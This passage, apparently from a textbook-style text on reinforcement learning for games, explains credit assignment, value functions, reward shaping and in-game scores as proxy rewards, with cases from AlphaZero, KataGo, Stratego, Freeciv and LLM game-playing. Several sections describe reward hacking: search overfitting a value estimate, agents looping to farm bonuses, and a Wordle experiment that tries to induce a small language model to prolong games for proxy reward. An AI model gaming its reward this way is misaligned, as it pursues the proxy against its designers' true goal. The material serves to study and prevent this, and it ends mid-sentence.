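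The error on the second move is more serious. At λ = 0, the program rewards the blunder with +0.3, and nothing cancels this because the other available moves led to different positions. The program will therefore play the blunder more often. Overestimating a position by *e* raises the credit of the move leading to it by (1 − λ)*e*, which here is 0.7 at λ = 0, 0.07 at λ = 0.9 and 0 at λ = 1. A high λ reduces this bias but makes the credit depend more on the final result, which is noisy. More games will reduce the noise. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because it may leave the program with a poor policy even with unlimited data.

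Further games will correct the overestimate as long as the program keeps reaching the position. With α = 0.1 and results that average 0.2, the estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.44 after ten visits and 0.29 after twenty.

A value function's estimate can also fall too late. If an early mistake loses the game but the estimate stays at 0.6 until the last two turns, one-step credit puts nearly all the blame on those two turns. Pignatelli and colleagues warn more generally that most credit assignment methods treat closeness in time as a sign of causation, so they reinforce actions just before a success even when a much earlier one was responsible.

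### Checkers, backgammon and Go

Arthur Samuel, at IBM, used a form of temporal-difference learning in his checkers program in the 1950s, long before the method had a name. The program scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It then looked several moves ahead and adjusted the weights to bring the position's immediate score closer to the score found by the search.

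Samuel's program made these adjustments without using the final result. This is risky because estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, a program that gives every position the same score makes no temporal-difference errors. Samuel therefore fixed the weight on piece advantage, which tied the scores to something that usually goes with winning and meant that his program, in effect, learned from a proxy reward.

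In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon on the actual results of games. A neural network estimated the outcome from each position, and TD(λ) updated the network as the program played against itself. On each turn, TD-Gammon chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimate. After up to 1.5 million games, it played nearly as well as the best humans. The dice helped by forcing it into a wide variety of positions, including ones it would not have chosen.

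AlphaGo's developers went back to Monte Carlo targets for their value network. At first they trained it on every position from complete games, and it memorised the results. Successive positions in Go differ by only one stone but share the same target, so a long game provides far less independent evidence than its length suggests. They solved the problem by generating 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

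### What AlphaZero learns from the result and from search

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single neural network with two outputs: a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* for the position. Training minimises

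loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the network's value estimate towards the game's result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second moves the network's move probabilities towards π, the probabilities produced by a search. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small.

The value target is plain Monte Carlo, so every position in a game gets the game's result as its label. A single label gives little information about any particular move, but over many games the network learns which kinds of positions lead to wins.

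The search turns value estimates into credit for individual moves. AlphaZero uses a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* that evaluates positions with a value network instead of playing each game to the end. Each simulation follows promising moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then includes that value in the average for each move along the path.

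Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a typical rule for choosing which move to follow. His program KataGo is an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's design. At each step, it picks the move with the highest value of

V(a) + 1.1 · p(a) · √(total simulations) / (1 + simulations of a)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.4. After 15 simulations, 10 have tried A, with an average value of 0.50, and 5 have tried B, with an average value of 0.58. The rule gives A a score of 0.73 and B a score of 0.86, so the next simulation tries B.

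If the search ends with 200 simulations of A and 600 of B, the target π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Training then lowers A's score in the network in proportion to 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 and raises B's by the same amount, whether the program wins or loses the game. Because the search compares moves from the same position, AlphaZero, unlike the plain policy gradient, can correct a blunder even in a game it won.

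AlphaZero needs both the final result and the search's output as training targets. The final result connects the search's values to winning, a connection that Samuel's method lacked. Without the search, the policy would have to learn from whole-game results or from one-step changes in a noisy estimate.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the previous best programs in both games had relied on evaluation rules specific to each game. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

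### KataGo's separate signal for each part of the board

Wu observes that AlphaZero's value function learns from only one noisy, binary result per game. In Go, the final ownership of the board determines the winner, because each player scores a point for every location they occupy or surround and the second player gets a fixed bonus. KataGo uses this finer information by learning to predict the owner of every location and the final score, as well as who will win.

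The ownership part of the loss is

−(1.5/b²) · Σ log(probability given to the actual owner)

where *b* is the width of the board and the sum runs over all its locations. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 90% chance of owning each of 40 points in one corner of a 19×19 board, and White takes them all. KataGo also gives 90% to the correct owner of each of the other 321 points. The corner contributes 1.5/361 × 40 × 2.30 = 0.38 to the loss, and the rest of the board contributes 1.5/361 × 321 × 0.105 = 0.14. About 73% of the loss therefore comes from the 11% of the board that KataGo misjudged. The final result would have shown only that Black lost.

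Wu argues that this localised error lets the network assign credit from fewer games. He tested the idea by removing individual features from KataGo and training each version for about two days. He compared the versions using Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%.

| Feature removed | Elo rating | Training time needed to reach that rating, with the feature removed ÷ with it |
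|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Mixture of long and short searches | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's next move | 1255 | 1.30 |

Removing the ownership and score predictions lowered the program's rating by 190 Elo points, so the complete version would be expected to score about 75% against the reduced one. This was the largest drop from removing any of the six features Wu tested. The experiment removed both predictions together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Wu also describes the time factors as approximate. The benefit lasted until the end of the runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals.

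KataGo mixed long and short searches to get more game results from the same computing time. Good move targets need long searches, but the value function needs many finished games. KataGo initially searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per turn. This let it play more than twice as many games as it could have with 600-position searches throughout. It trained only on the turns with long searches.

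Predicting territory is safer than rewarding it. A reward for territory would encourage KataGo to take more territory than it needed, even at some risk to the win. KataGo's ownership predictions only help to train the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reports attacks on KataGo, notes that the program does not use these predictions to choose its moves.

Wu suggests using the method wherever the desired result is a sum or other combination of smaller events, or is highly correlated with them. Go suits it unusually well because territory adds up to the score. In chess, a network that predicted the final material would get a less direct signal about why it lost, because checkmate is not a sum of material.

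### Long games with hidden pieces

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see the type of an enemy piece only when it fights. A game can last for hundreds of moves, and a bad arrangement at the start may not cause trouble until near the end.

Hidden information also makes a move's value harder to define. The value of a bluff with a weak piece depends on how often the player makes the same move with a strong one, because a good opponent will respond to the player's habits. As the two sides adapt to each other, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it would in rock-paper-scissors.

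Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems in DeepMind's program DeepNash, which does not use search. They stored complete games and computed the value targets backwards from the end. To minimize bias, they used exact full returns, which corresponds to λ close to 1.

The training method adds a small reward term to every move to prevent the policies from circling. It subtracts η log(π/π_ref) from the player's reward, where π is the probability the player's policy gives to the chosen move, π_ref is the probability under a reference policy and η is 0.2. It adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. For example, choosing a move with probability 0.5 when the reference gives it 0.25 lowers the player's reward by 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.14. Once training settles,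 the new policy becomes the reference and the process repeats. In theory, the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game, which doesn't have the added rewards.

DeepNash won over 97% of its games against other programs and 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the site's rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that its human opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

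Sokota and colleagues have a rival program, Ataraxos, but they put it through a more demanding test. Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, played 20 games against it over three weeks, knowing that it would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

Ataraxos handles credit very differently from DeepNash. For moves, it uses λ = 0.5 to estimate advantages and λ = 0.8 to train the value function. At λ = 0.5, a prediction error ten of the player's turns later is weighted by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Its training games averaged nearly 1,300 moves, so the result of a game has almost no direct effect on the credit for an early move. The result affects that credit mainly through the value function, which learns over many games what early positions are worth. Ataraxos can therefore start learning from a game before it ends.

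Credit for the initial arrangement of the pieces comes from the final result, as in a Monte Carlo method. A separate network places the pieces one at a time and predicts the result after each placement. Sokota and colleagues used λ = 0 for moves in Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

These programs show that both full-game returns and very short ones can produce strong play in long games. They don't show which is better, because Ataraxos also differs from DeepNash in its network, updates and use of search. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, but it is impossible to say how much of the saving came from the choice of λ.

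Ataraxos also learns only from moves whose estimated advantage has an absolute value that is in the top quarter and at least 0.01. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the program's play, for reasons that Sokota and colleagues say need further study. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used similar filtering in a real-time strategy game with hidden information and halved the computation needed for each round. Their program learned from wins and losses alone and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The filter may discard a decisive move if errors in the value function make its estimated advantage too small.

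### What a win-or-loss reward protects against

A win-or-loss reward gives a program little opportunity to learn the wrong goal. AlphaZero gets no reward for keeping its queen or prolonging a game it is winning, so training encourages these only when they help it win. Its designers only had to score the final position according to the rules.

Even with a terminal reward, designers may have to decide what counts as a result. Online Stratego games end in a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100. They found that the stricter rule produced a better player, perhaps because it discouraged time-wasting.

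The value function is the larger gap in this protection. The result is not available during a game, so the program chooses moves with high estimated values. The value function then serves as a proxy reward, and search tends to select moves that it overestimates. Suppose a position has 35 legal moves, each with a true value of 0.5, and the program's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The move with the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error, so its estimate will be about 0.6 on average, although the move is no better than the others.

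AlphaZero's search reduces the effect of errors in individual value estimates by averaging the estimates for many positions that follow each move. Averaging cannot remove an error that all those estimates share, such as treating a doomed group of stones in Go as safe.

Ataraxos provides direct evidence of the danger. For each move, it guesses the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations for up to 40 moves with its own move network, and averages the resulting estimates to get a value *q*. It then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to

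[e^q · ρ^α · π^β]^(1/(α+β))

where π is the move network's policy and ρ is a near-random policy. The weights α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 set the strength of two KL penalties, which hold the search close to those policies. If the two policies treat two moves equally and the search values one of them 0.05 higher, that move becomes e^(0.05/0.022), or about 10, times as likely. With β = 0, the ratio is e²⁵, about 70 billion, so the program simply plays whichever move has the highest estimate.

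The move network alone had an Elo rating of 2095. Adding search with a penalty of β = 0.02 raised it to 2218, while search with no penalty (β = 0) lowered it to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty overfitted to quirks of the move network that other opponents did not share. A stronger penalty, β = 0.05, gave a rating of 2160, which suggests that too strong a penalty also weakens play, although the margins of error overlap.

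This result fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if the move network is the base policy and the search's estimate is the proxy. A restricted search using the estimates improved play, so they were useful. But maximising them freely made the program weaker than it had been without search, even though the reward for winning was correct throughout.

More self-play will not necessarily fix such errors. It corrects the estimates for positions that the program reaches, but both sides of a self-play game tend to avoid the same positions and make the same misjudgments. Playing against outside opponents and comparing the predicted chances of winning with the results is a better check. If a program wins only 60% of the games in which it predicted a 90% chance, its value function is too optimistic about those games, even though its reward is what the designer intended.

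## Intermediate rewards and in-game scores as substitutes for winning

A value function takes many games to learn, so a designer who already knows something about the game may prefer to add intermediate rewards, such as for capturing a piece or raising the score. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. It can speed up learning, but the program may end up playing for the added rewards instead of trying to win. One kind of added reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged if the learner sums rewards to the end of the game, but most in-game scores don't have this guarantee.

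### Farming a bonus in a loop

Suppose an army in a war game must take three towns in a row before it can attack the enemy capital. The player loses 1 point each turn, except on the turn that captures the capital, which earns 100 points and ends the game. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every town captured.

An army that marches straight to the capital earns 3 − 1 = 2 for each of the three towns and then 100, for a total of 106. It could instead take the first town, withdraw so that the enemy retakes it, and then take it again. The capture earns 2 and the withdrawal loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. With no turn limit and no discount, the army does best by never attacking the capital. A discount makes the direct march better only if it is steep enough. At γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 and the direct march about 103, but at γ = 0.999 the figures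 are about 501 and 106.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the same rewards for a bicycle and quotes a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated rider for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The boat in CoastRunners similarly built up its score by repeatedly hitting targets that reappeared.

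The obvious fix for the war game is to subtract 3 points whenever the army loses a town. The round trip then gains 2 points and loses 4, so looping no longer raises the score.

### Why rewarding a change in potential is safe

The repaired bonus depends only on how many towns the army holds before and after each turn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

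F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount used in training. In the war game, Φ is 3 times the number of towns held. The theorem states that adding F to the rewards leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was.

To prove it, take any game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T. The extra rewards, discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

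The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the player did. Every policy's expected return from s₀ falls by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

The same argument works from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy, and let V(s) be the state's value. With shaping, they become

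Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The advantage of an action is Q minus V, so it does not change at all.

In the war game, the direct march now earns 2 for each town and 100 − 9 = 91 for the capital, because the potential drops from 9 to 0 when the game ends. The total is 97, the same as with no bonus. (The army starts with no towns, so Φ(s₀) is 0.)

From a given starting position, the shaped reward therefore ranks all policies as the original reward does. This makes it one of the rare proxies that are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change is safe in every game, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. A plain bonus for captures may do no harm in a particular game, but showing this requires knowledge of that game.

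Judging by the formulas, a good potential Φ is close to the value function of the best policy. If the two were equal, the best move in any state would have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse move a negative one, so the program could learn from each move immediately. Designers don't have that function, but they may be able to estimate it roughly. Klassen describes a grid in which each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and gives a reward of −1. A sensible potential there is −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, because it estimates the total reward still to come.

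### The potential of a finished game

If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the original problem comes back. Take the earlier example of a chess program that keeps its queen and draws, and another that gives up its queen and wins. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a draw, the potential is 0.1 times the lead in material, and the first program finishes 9 points ahead and the second 9 points behind. If the designer calculates the potential of the final position like any other, the draw earns 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 and the win earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the final potential is 0, the draw earns 0 and the win earns 1.

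*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a similar example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, so a program trained with the shaped reward chooses the ending with no reward. The same condition applies to games that stop at a turn limit.

### Several players

With several learners, no single policy is best, because each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. If the other players' policies are fixed, the cancelling sum lowers the return of all of one player's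 policies by the same amount, so that player's best responses stay the same. This holds however many players receive a shaping reward. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also proved the result for general-sum games.

Most games have more than one equilibrium, though, and shaping can change which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two learners. The first player chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one, where both players choose *a* or *b* at the same time. The reward there is 10 if their choices match and -10 if they differ. The three equilibria are taking the safe branch, matching on *a* and matching on *b*.

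| Extra reward | What the learners settled on |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that rises towards matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potential that rises towards a mismatch | The safe branch |
| Plain bonus of 30 for reaching a mismatch, with smaller ones on the way | The mismatch |

The badly chosen potential kept the players from the best result, but even it did not make them mismatch, because mismatching was never an equilibrium. The plain bonus did change the equilibria, because its 30 points outweigh a loss of 10.

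In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result, so it matters less which one training finds. In bargaining, different equilibria can give the two sides very different shares, and a potential that preserves every equilibrium may still help one side.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Devlin and Kudenko extend an earlier proof that a learner with a table of estimates behaves the same whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with Φ added to its estimates. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start only if the potential is good. Otherwise, it adds errors that the learner must correct. In their coordination game, the learners with the bad potential converged after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for those without shaping, but they reached the worse equilibrium.

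*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that designers need knowledge of the task to choose a potential that does not hinder training, and proposes using the program's own value estimate as the potential. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, studies that report faster learning have mostly used grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successful robots learned from direct bonuses that the theorem does not cover.

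Potential-based shaping has no effect on some methods, such as GRPO, which compares several attempts that begin in the same state. Without a discount, shaping lowers the total reward of each attempt by the same amount, Φ(s₀), which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help only if the learner uses the intermediate rewards before they have all cancelled.

The proof also assumes exact expected returns and the full sum of rewards. A neural network that trains on a limited number of games can only estimate expected returns, and many programs give less weight to later rewards. Errors in the potential can then affect what the program learns.

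### How often the score points the wrong way

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an in-game score is misleading. It defines a *scoreboard trap* as a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome.

They took positions from recorded games and played each one to the end many times to estimate its outcome. They then paired positions from similar stages of different games. They counted only pairs whose estimated outcomes differed by more than twice the standard error, so that chance would explain few of the differences.

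| Game | Current score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |
| Go (9×9 board) | Lead in area | 39% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the other players | 18% |
| Chess | Material | 16% |
| Settlers of Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |

In Othello, the player with fewer discs goes on to win more often than the leader. The rates depend on who plays the games. The Hearts players moved at random, and the Go positions came from a deliberately weak search program, so stronger players might produce different rates.

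The rest of the study concerns Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Players found cities, research technologies, build armies and negotiate or fight with their neighbours. The score counts citizens, technologies, wonders and culture, among other things. Under the default rules, building a unit of settlers removes two citizens from a city, so the score can make a player about to found a new city look weaker than one who is not.

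Freeciv's trap rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of a 120-turn game to 8% in the last. This is partly because Liu and colleagues define the outcome as the player's score at the end, so the current score must eventually agree with it. The study therefore tests whether the current score predicts the final score, not whether a high final score is a good substitute for winning.

Some traps might arise only because one map is richer than another, so Liu and colleagues also compared games that started from the same saved position and reached the same turn. In turns 50 to 69, 22% of these pairs were traps, compared with 4% of pairs with different starts. A good start raises both the current and the final score, which makes the current score look reliable when the starts differ. The 22% rate is the relevant one for a learner, which has to compare moves from the same start.

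### Asking a model which position is better

Liu and colleagues showed five OpenAI models pairs of Freeciv positions as text and asked which would lead to the better outcome. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right on 26% to 34% of trap pairs, with GPT-6 Astra the most accurate, and on 79% to 82% of other pairs, which suggests that they mostly followed the score. Warning them in the prompt that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs only to between 32% and 38%.

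If 26% of pairs are traps, always choosing the higher score is right 74% of the time. Astra would be right about 69% of the time at the accuracies above, so a designer would do better using the score alone.

Liu and colleagues trained their own judge using *replay branching*. Their software saves a game, restarts it several times with different random seeds, and lets Freeciv's built-in players finish each copy. For example, suppose position A has a score of 30 and position B has 24. Eight replays from A end with an average score of 41, and eight from B average 52. If each average has a standard error of 3, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2. The gap of 11 is more than twice that, so the pair is a trap and its correct label is B.

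These labels describe how well Freeciv's built-in players would do from each position. Another player might do better from position A. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by adding labels from their agent's own games.

The judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 10,800 labelled pairs. On pairs from games it had not seen, it judged 77.5% of trap pairs and 87.8% of the others correctly. It still used the scores, but also other information. Its accuracy on trap pairs fell to 69% when Liu and colleagues hid the scores, and to 11% when they showed it only the scores.

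A cheaper method is to train the judge on a strong model's preferences between positions. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences on 3,592 pairs. The resulting judge copied the model's mistakes and was right on 39.1% of traps. The main judge was right on 77.5%, but it had three times as many training pairs. An otherwise identical judge trained on the replay outcomes of the same 3,592 pairs was right on 61.0%. The margins of error for the two judges trained on the same pairs only just overlap, so the source of the labels probably matters a great deal.

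They also trained a value network to predict the final score from a single position. It fitted its training positions well but was right on only 52% of a set of traps, compared with the judge's 69%. Under a different set of Freeciv rules, which neither the judge nor the value network had trained on, the judge scored 59%, the value network 62% and Astra 49%. The judge's differences from the other two were within the margin of error, so its large lead holds only for the rules it trained on.

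### Turning comparisons into a reward

A potential must give each position a number, but the judge only compares positions. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a new position with a *reference set* of positions from nearby turns whose final scores are known. They average the judge's estimated probabilities that the new position is better than each reference position, and take the final score at that quantile of the reference scores.

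Suppose the reference positions ended with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge puts the probability that the new position is better than each at 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.15. The average is 0.60. The point 60% of the way along the list lies between 20 and 30, and interpolation gives a potential of 28.

A potential of this kind cannot exceed the best reference score, so it stops distinguishing between positions once the agent surpasses the reference set. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a new set after every four training updates and adopted it only if its potentials had a rank correlation of at least 0.2 with the final scores of later games. In one run, replacing a set whose scores ranged from 7 to 33 with one ranging from 2 to 36 turned a slight decline in training scores into a slight rise.

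The original proof covers only a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, later extended it to potentials that change during learning. The Freeciv agent departs from the theorem in another way, through its advantage formula:

Aₜ = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ[Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ[R − Φ(s_T)]

The sum runs from k = t to T − 1, and R is the actual final score. This is generalized advantage estimation with the judge's potential in place of a value function. The last bracket adds the final score and subtracts the remaining potential, as the theorem requires.

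At λ = 1, the later potentials cancel, leaving Aₜ = R − Φ(sₜ). Φ(sₜ) is then only a *baseline*, the same number subtracted for every move available from sₜ, so its errors cannot favor one move over another on average.

When λ is below 1, the potentials no longer cancel, so the judge's errors distort the credit just as a value function's errors do. At λ = 0.9, for example, overrating a position by 10 points gives the move that reached it one extra point of credit.

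Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.9, which gives the final score a weight of 0.35 in the credit for a decision 10 steps before the end, and 0.005 for one 50 steps before. For most of the game, the agent therefore learns almost entirely from the judge, and the theorem no longer protects it from the judge's mistakes. In return, it gets much earlier feedback on each decision. Setting λ below 1 is unusual for language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all training methods for these models use full returns.

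### Training the Freeciv agent

The agent, a language model with 8 billion parameters, controlled one of four players. It trained in four phases of 768 games each. Games started with 20 turns left in the first phase, then 40, 80 and the full 120. Liu and colleagues compared the judge's reward with two simpler ones, the final score alone (with GRPO-style credit) and the current in-game score. They trained three times with each reward and tested the agents from 45 new positions. The table gives the average rise in final score during each phase.

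| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| In-game score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| In-game score early, judge later | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score early, judge later | – | – | – | 5.15 |

The judge was most useful with 80 turns left, when traps were still common. Its gain of 8.94 was 77% larger than the gain from the final score, and it was ahead in all three runs. The in-game score barely helped in that phase. However, each agent began the phase where its earlier training had left it. In the previous phase, the judge-trained agent had gained only about half as much as the agent trained on the final score, so some of its later gain may have been catching up.

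The in-game score did poorly even though, across all the training games, it ranked positions by their final scores better than the judge did at every stage. In turns 50 to 69, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.78, against 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge. The comparison of games from the same start suggests that much of this correlation came from differences in how well the games had started, which do not help an agent choose between moves.

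In the first 30 turns, the judge could hardly tell positions apart at all, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. Liu and colleagues therefore tried hybrid rewards that began with one of the simpler signals and gave the judge a weight of

w(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u − 35)/5))

at turn *u*. The weight is 0.12 at turn 25, 0.5 at turn 35 and 0.88 at turn 45. Both hybrids gained more than 5 points in the last phase. The reverse order, with the judge early and the final score later, gained only 1.76.

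Replacing the final score with the judge's opinion of the final position worked badly. With 40 turns left, this version's training score did not improve. The comparison isn't perfect, because this version started from the untrained model, but it suggests that the judge's opinion cannot replace the actual result.

After all four phases, the agents played full games:

| Reward used in training | Average final score | Games in which the agent was eliminated |
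|---|---|---|
| Final score early, judge later | 23.35 | 4.0% |
| In-game score | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Final score only | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| In-game score early, judge later | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Judge | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| No training | 7.38 | 30.0% |

The best hybrid finished 0.06 points ahead of the agent trained on the in-game score. This lead means little, because gains within a single phase often differed by several points between runs of the same method. Training mattered far more than the choice of reward. The best agent that used prompting instead of training scored 13.23.

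The agent trained on the judge alone scored lowest of the trained agents, mainly because other players eliminated it more often and an elimination counts as 0. Dividing each agent's average score by the share of games it survived gives about 23.6 for this agent, compared with 24.1 for the agent trained on the in-game score and 24.2 for the one trained on the final score. The judge-trained agent may have learned to build positions that the judge rated highly but that were easier to conquer. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

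Scoreboard traps were therefore common in Freeciv, but rewarding the in-game score did little harm to the trained agent. The study may understate the danger, because it measured success by the in-game score on the last turn. Training was also short, so the agent had little time to find ways to exploit the score. Rewarding the score might do more harm to an agent that trains for much longer, or one whose success depends on winning rather than scoring.

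### Seven failed attempts to produce farming

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to induce reward hacking in Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden word. It is one person's report on the forum LessWrong, based on a very small language model and a single run of each setup. The evidence is weak, but the report includes failures that a researcher might easily have left out.

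After each guess, Wordle marks a letter green if it is in the right place and yellow if it is in the word but in the wrong place. The experimenter first taught the model to play reasonably well, then trained it with GRPO on rewards for colored letters. The true reward was higher for solving the word in fewer guesses. The result counted as hacking only if this training raised the colored-letter reward and lowered the true reward.

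The proxies were plausible. Even the one that rewarded yellow letters more than green ones had a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward. The experimenter rejected a proxy that rewarded only yellow letters, because a competent player scored worse on it than a random player.

In the first four attempts, the reward was an average over guesses. The experimenter calculated that the best exploits would raise it by only 0.03 to 0.04, and the model mostly responded by playing better. The share of words it solved rose from 57.5% to 66.5% in one of these attempts and to 68% in another. The fifth attempt summed the reward over all guesses, which favors longer games, but the model's true reward still improved.

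The sixth attempt combined this sum with the higher reward for yellow. A player could now earn about 2 by solving the word quickly, and about 1.2 more by deliberately prolonging the game. This time farming appeared partway through training, when the average game lengthened to the full six guesses and the reward rose to 2.75. By the end, the average game had shortened to 3.75 guesses and the reward had fallen to 1.73. A seventh attempt removed the KL penalty, in case it was pulling the model back to its original play, but the final model still was not hacking.

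The size of the incentive seems to matter, since farming appeared only after the experimenter had greatly increased the reward for it. But it cannot be the only factor, because the last two attempts offered the large incentive and still did not reproduce it. With one short run of each, it is impossible to say whether longer training would have brought the farming back.

The model was capable of hacking. The experimenter later trained it to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow letters for the first few guesses and then solved the word. Its colored-letter reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527, but its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer to find the answer. The share of words it solved rose from 53.0% to 64.5%, so the model would have seemed better by that measure alone.

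## Crediting whole turns when a language model plays

A language model usually writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each move. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to play three simple games against themselves. By the end of training, games averaged about 9.6 moves, with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per move, so a single win or loss was the only feedback on some 19,000 tokens. Most methods for this setting assign credit to whole turns and give every token in a turn the same share.

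### The turn as the unit of decision

In a *token-level decision process*, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In a *turn-level decision process*, the state is the situation in the game at the start of a turn, and the action is the player's complete reply, including its reasoning and its move. The game's rules apply only once the reply is finished. If the game has hidden information, the state must also include the earlier moves, because they may reveal something about the opponent's cards.

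Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, write the connection between the two levels as

π(reply | state) = π(o₁ | state) · π(o₂ | state, o₁) · … · π(o_T | state, o₁, …, o_T₋₁)

where o₁ to o_T are the tokens of the reply. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token. When the policy gradient makes a reply more likely, it therefore pushes each of its tokens with the same weight, the advantage of the turn. This reduces the problem from thousands of decisions to about five per player, but it doesn't show which words in the reply mattered.

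### A separate baseline for each game and seat

SPIRAL trains one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a negotiation over five resources that the players value differently, and Kuhn Poker, in which each player holds one of three cards and can bet one chip. The only reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract the average result. In a zero-sum game, though, the average over both sides is always 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average *b* for each game and each seat (moving first or second):

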